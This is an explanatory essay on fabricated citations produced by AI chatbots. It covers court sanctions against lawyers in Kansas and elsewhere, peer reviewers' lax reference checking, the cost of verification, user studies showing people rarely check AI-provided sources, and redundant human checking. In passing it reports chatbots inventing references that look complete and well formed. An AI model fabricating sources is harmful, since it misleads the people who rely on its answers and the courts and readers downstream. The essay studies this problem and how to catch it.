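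Journal reviewers have no such motive, because nobody loses a case over a fabricated reference, and they can recommend a paper without opening any of its references. *GhostCite* includes a survey of 30 reviewers, in which 77% said they did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fabricated one in a submission. If they came across a suspicious reference, 44% said they would ignore it or look into it privately. The sample is small, but the results fit the evidence that peer review removes few fabrications from the papers journals accept.

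The institutions also differ in their power to demand an explanation. The Kansas judge ordered every lawyer who had signed the briefs to account for them under penalty of perjury, which established who had read the briefs. A publisher can only question its authors and reject or retract the paper if their answers are poor. A librarian can ask where a citation came from, but the reader doesn't have to answer.

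### What checking costs

If a manuscript has 40 references and a person needs three minutes to look up each one, checking the list takes two hours. Checking 1,000 such manuscripts for a conference would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee.

A program can do the routine lookups and leave only the flagged references to a person. Each flagged reference will take longer to check than an average one, because the easy searches have already failed, so we assume ten minutes. As in the earlier conference example, we also assume that 0.2% of the references are fabricated and that the program catches 95% of those. We assume the person makes no mistakes.

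| Method | References a person examines | Hours of work | Fabrications found, of 80 | Hours per fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 40,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 25 |
| Program with a 1% false alarm rate | 475 | 79 | 76 | 1 |
| Program with a 5% false alarm rate | 2,072 | 345 | 76 | 4.5 |
| Program with a 50% false alarm rate | 20,036 | 3,339 | 76 | 44 |

With a 1% false alarm rate, the program cuts the human work from two hours per manuscript to about five minutes. With a 50% rate, close to that of several free tools in Badalova and Mayr's test, using the program takes longer than checking every reference by hand. On these assumptions, it saves time only if it flags fewer than 30% of the references, because checking a flagged reference takes ten minutes and an ordinary lookup takes three.

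İlter's audit suggests that a good program can stay well below that limit. It sent 326 of 9,012 references (3.6%) to manual review. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take 54 hours, compared with 451 hours to look up every reference by hand.

These figures cover only the existence check. If a reader needs 15 minutes to find the relevant passage in a source and compare it with the claim, a support check of 40 references takes ten hours. A conference is unlikely to pay for that, and no program yet does it reliably. An author who has read the sources has already done most of the support check. Confirming a title and DOI with the article open might take half a minute, or 20 minutes for all 40.

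Of the three institutions, only courts can regularly make the person at fault pay for the search. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. But opponents cannot count on being paid. The Kansas court noted that a judge who starts Rule 11 proceedings without a request from the other side cannot award legal fees. Overstock had found the errors, but the court awarded it nothing for the work.

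### How often people check AI output

Most people who receive an AI answer with sources do not look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) describe a randomized experiment they ran in March 2024. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five. For part of the group, the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

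Participants checked a citation in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so fewer still can have read the source. More than half of those who saw citations never checked one during the session. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although they trusted relevant citations more than random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

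People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Participants in the experiment chose whether to check, so doubt may have led people to check, seeing an irrelevant address may have lowered their trust, or both may be true.

A later user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), found similar behavior with commercial chatbots. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. User satisfaction was high even for systems with less accurate references. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which reviews earlier research, likewise reports that people often don't open clickable sources and that the presence of sources makes them more confident.

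None of these participants had to put their name to the answer, so they had less reason to check than a lawyer or an author has. Researchers seem to check more, but many still don't. In the *GhostCite* survey, 39 of 94 authors (41%) said they pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of 75 who used AI, 13 (17%) cited papers it suggested without reading them. Ignorance of the problem cannot explain much of this, because 41% of the AI users said they came across fabricated citations often or very often.

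Effort probably explains more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favorable view of AI. Looking up a reference is the same kind of extra work, since accepting it takes no time.

### Why several checkers can miss the same error

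A reference may pass an author, two or three co-authors, an editor and several reviewers before publication. If each of them checked independently, the chance that a fabrication escaped would be the product of their miss rates:

chance of escape = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃ × …

If two people each miss 30% of errors, together they would miss 9%, and a third person with the same miss rate would reduce that to 2.7%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses the same figures and explains why the combined rates are too low. People who know that somebody else is doing the same task may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. The calculation therefore has to use the second person's miss rate among errors the first person let through. If a colleague's approval raises that rate from 30% to 70%, the two people together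 miss 21% of errors.

#### The local lawyers

In a Delaware federal case in November 2026, the local lawyer took responsibility for false citations in a brief he said he had received at the last minute, and he was not fined. The magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two lawyers, according to Law360.

The Kansas order describes a similar situation in much more detail. Five lawyers signed two briefs and none of them checked the authorities:

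- Sandeep Seth, who wrote the faulty passages, took the citations from ChatGPT. He was caring for dying relatives at the time. He said he had meant to check, and either thought he already had or forgot.
- Michael Doell, a junior lawyer at another firm, added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical changes to Seth's main brief. Nobody had asked him to review a senior colleague's research.
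- Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and Kenneth Kula, who was abroad on vacation when Seth's work went in, never read the briefs.
- David Cooper, the local lawyer, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read both in full, but relied on the drafters for the citations because none of them caught his eye.

If each of the five had independently had a 50% chance of looking up the cases, the chance that nobody would was one in 32. The real chance was much higher, because each had a reason to believe that checking was somebody else's job. Joe and Kula's firm also banned AI, and they argued that this left them no reason to suspect a problem. But the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere.

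Cooper had noticed an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, found the case and corrected it. A reader who looks up only citations that look odd will catch human slips like that one but miss fabricated citations, which tend to be complete and well formed. This is a second reason why checks are not independent. Even people who stay careful can all miss the same reference if they judge it by its appearance.

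The Kansas court held that the duty to check is "nondelegable", meaning a lawyer who signs cannot hand it to a colleague. It fined Seth $5,000 and barred him from the case, and fined Joe and Kula $3,000 each. Doell received no further penalty, because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". The court was especially concerned about local lawyers, since their signature gives a filing a presumption of legitimacy. A careless second signature can therefore do harm, because it leads the next reader to believe that someone has checked the filing.

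Supervision can fail in the same way within a firm. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a new lawyer in New York drafted a memorandum with false citations. The lawyer's supervisor did not read the cited cases and asked the local lawyer to sign and file the memorandum. The local lawyer did so without checking the citations. The supervisor then fired the new lawyer.

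#### What the experiments found

Experiments on double checks give mixed results. In one experiment that Cymek describes, people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if that reviewer had been less reliable. Two aviation studies found that pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone.

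Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. Participants searched 320 images for a rare target, as radiologists do with mammograms. When the second person could not see the first one's results, neither slacked. A second person who could see them spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first. Pairs still did far better than people working alone, finding an average of 6.1 of nine targets in the last part of this test, compared with 3.2.

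An extra check is therefore usually worth having, even if it catches less than the formula predicts. But Cymek's participants had one task and clear instructions to search. In an earlier study by the same group, people had several tasks at once, and the second checkers cut their effort considerably. Editors and lawyers work under conditions more like those in the earlier study, and nobody tells most peer reviewers to look up references.

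People can also check less carefully when a machine has checked first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session and then left out five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

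Both groups spent about the same time and looked at nearly all of each board, so a supervisor timing them would have seen no difference. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot were looking without paying full attention. The experiment was small and the task was visual, but an editor who receives a list of 40 references with three flagged may likewise study those three and skim the other 37, including any fabrication the program missed.

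### Whether disclosure and certificates change behavior

Many journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. The largest study of these policies is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which *PNAS* published in 2026. It covers the policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimates from word patterns how much of the text in 5.2 million papers came from AI. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and nearly all of those required disclosure. The estimated share of AI text grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

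He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found such statements in 76 papers, or 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but only about one in 40 papers with signs of AI writing disclosed it then.

The growth in AI use is weaker evidence against the policies than it looks. Most of the policies allow AI, so authors can use more of it without breaking a rule. The researchers, He and Bu, did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample. Their method also cannot distinguish sentences that AI polished from sentences it invented.

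The disclosure figure is harder to dismiss, because the policies call for disclosure. The search covered only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so it would have missed statements in cover letters, but few journals ask for them there. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of journals had one, so there is no sign that a policy made disclosure more likely, although 76 papers are too few to be sure.

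Authors may not disclose AI use because they fear reviewers will think less of the work, a possibility raised in the headline of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). They may also be unsure which uses they must declare. In Bradford's report for *The Scientist*, a critic named Glynn says publishers should stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary, and promptly retract papers when authors have clearly misused AI.

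None of this measures fabricated references, because whether an author discloses AI use doesn't show whether the references are real. A certificate that somebody has verified the citations addresses the problem more directly, but there seems to be no experiment on whether signing one makes people check.

Many hospitals have a similar, long-standing rule that two nurses must verify a high-risk drug before giving it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a research review, reports that nurses often skip the second check because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse or a feeling that it is unnecessary. It also warns that a completed form does not prove that the second nurse checked independently, since some just confirm what the first one tells them. Likewise, the five signatures in Kansas certified that the signers had made a reasonable inquiry, as any signature on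 a federal court filing does, but did not prove that they had.

Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers may not grasp the risk until every court makes them declare that they understand it and every state bar requires training. Even then, she expects some to sign the declaration and file fabricated citations anyway.

### Author responsibility or a check on entry

The argument for leaving responsibility with the author or filer is partly about cost. Authors can check a reference faster than anyone else, and they should be the only people who have read every source. They also benefit from the time AI saves. If an institution takes over the checking, opponents, taxpayers or other authors pay for that benefit.

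Authors and lawyers have always had a duty to check their citations, but many skip it for ordinary reasons. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, misplaced trust in colleagues and personal crises, all of which affected lawyers long before AI. A rule requiring checks also does little for people who don't know that chatbots invent sources, and others bear the consequences of their mistakes. For these reasons, Liu and colleagues want courts to consider screening citations at or before filing, and Topaz's team wants journals to verify references before peer review.

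Screening documents when they are submitted does not rely on anyone wanting or remembering to check the citations. False alarms are a serious objection to rejecting flagged documents automatically, but a weaker objection to asking the author or filer about the flagged citations.

Another objection is that authors may relax once they know a program will check their references, as the students did with the robot. A program that checks whether sources exist and catches 95% of fabrications lets one in 20 through, so authors would have to submit more than 20 times as many fabrications before more got past than with no screening. The danger is in errors the program does not look for, such as real sources cited for things they do not say. If authors became twice as careless, these errors would double and the screening would catch none of them.

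The two views are therefore compatible if each is applied to the check it suits. A program at the point of entry can cheaply establish whether most published works and decisions exist. Only the author can be expected to know what all the sources say, and a clean result from the program should not count as a defense if they don't say what the author claims. Archives are an exception because there is no complete index of their documents for a program to search.

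Institutions that screen citations could also measure how many fabricated ones they miss. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage because, as Cymek explains, people who rarely see a target tend to overlook it. A publisher could likewise add known fabricated references to copies of submissions before its staff check them. The share that staff failed to report would directly measure the miss rate, and removing the planted references before the manuscript moved on would avoid harming the authors.
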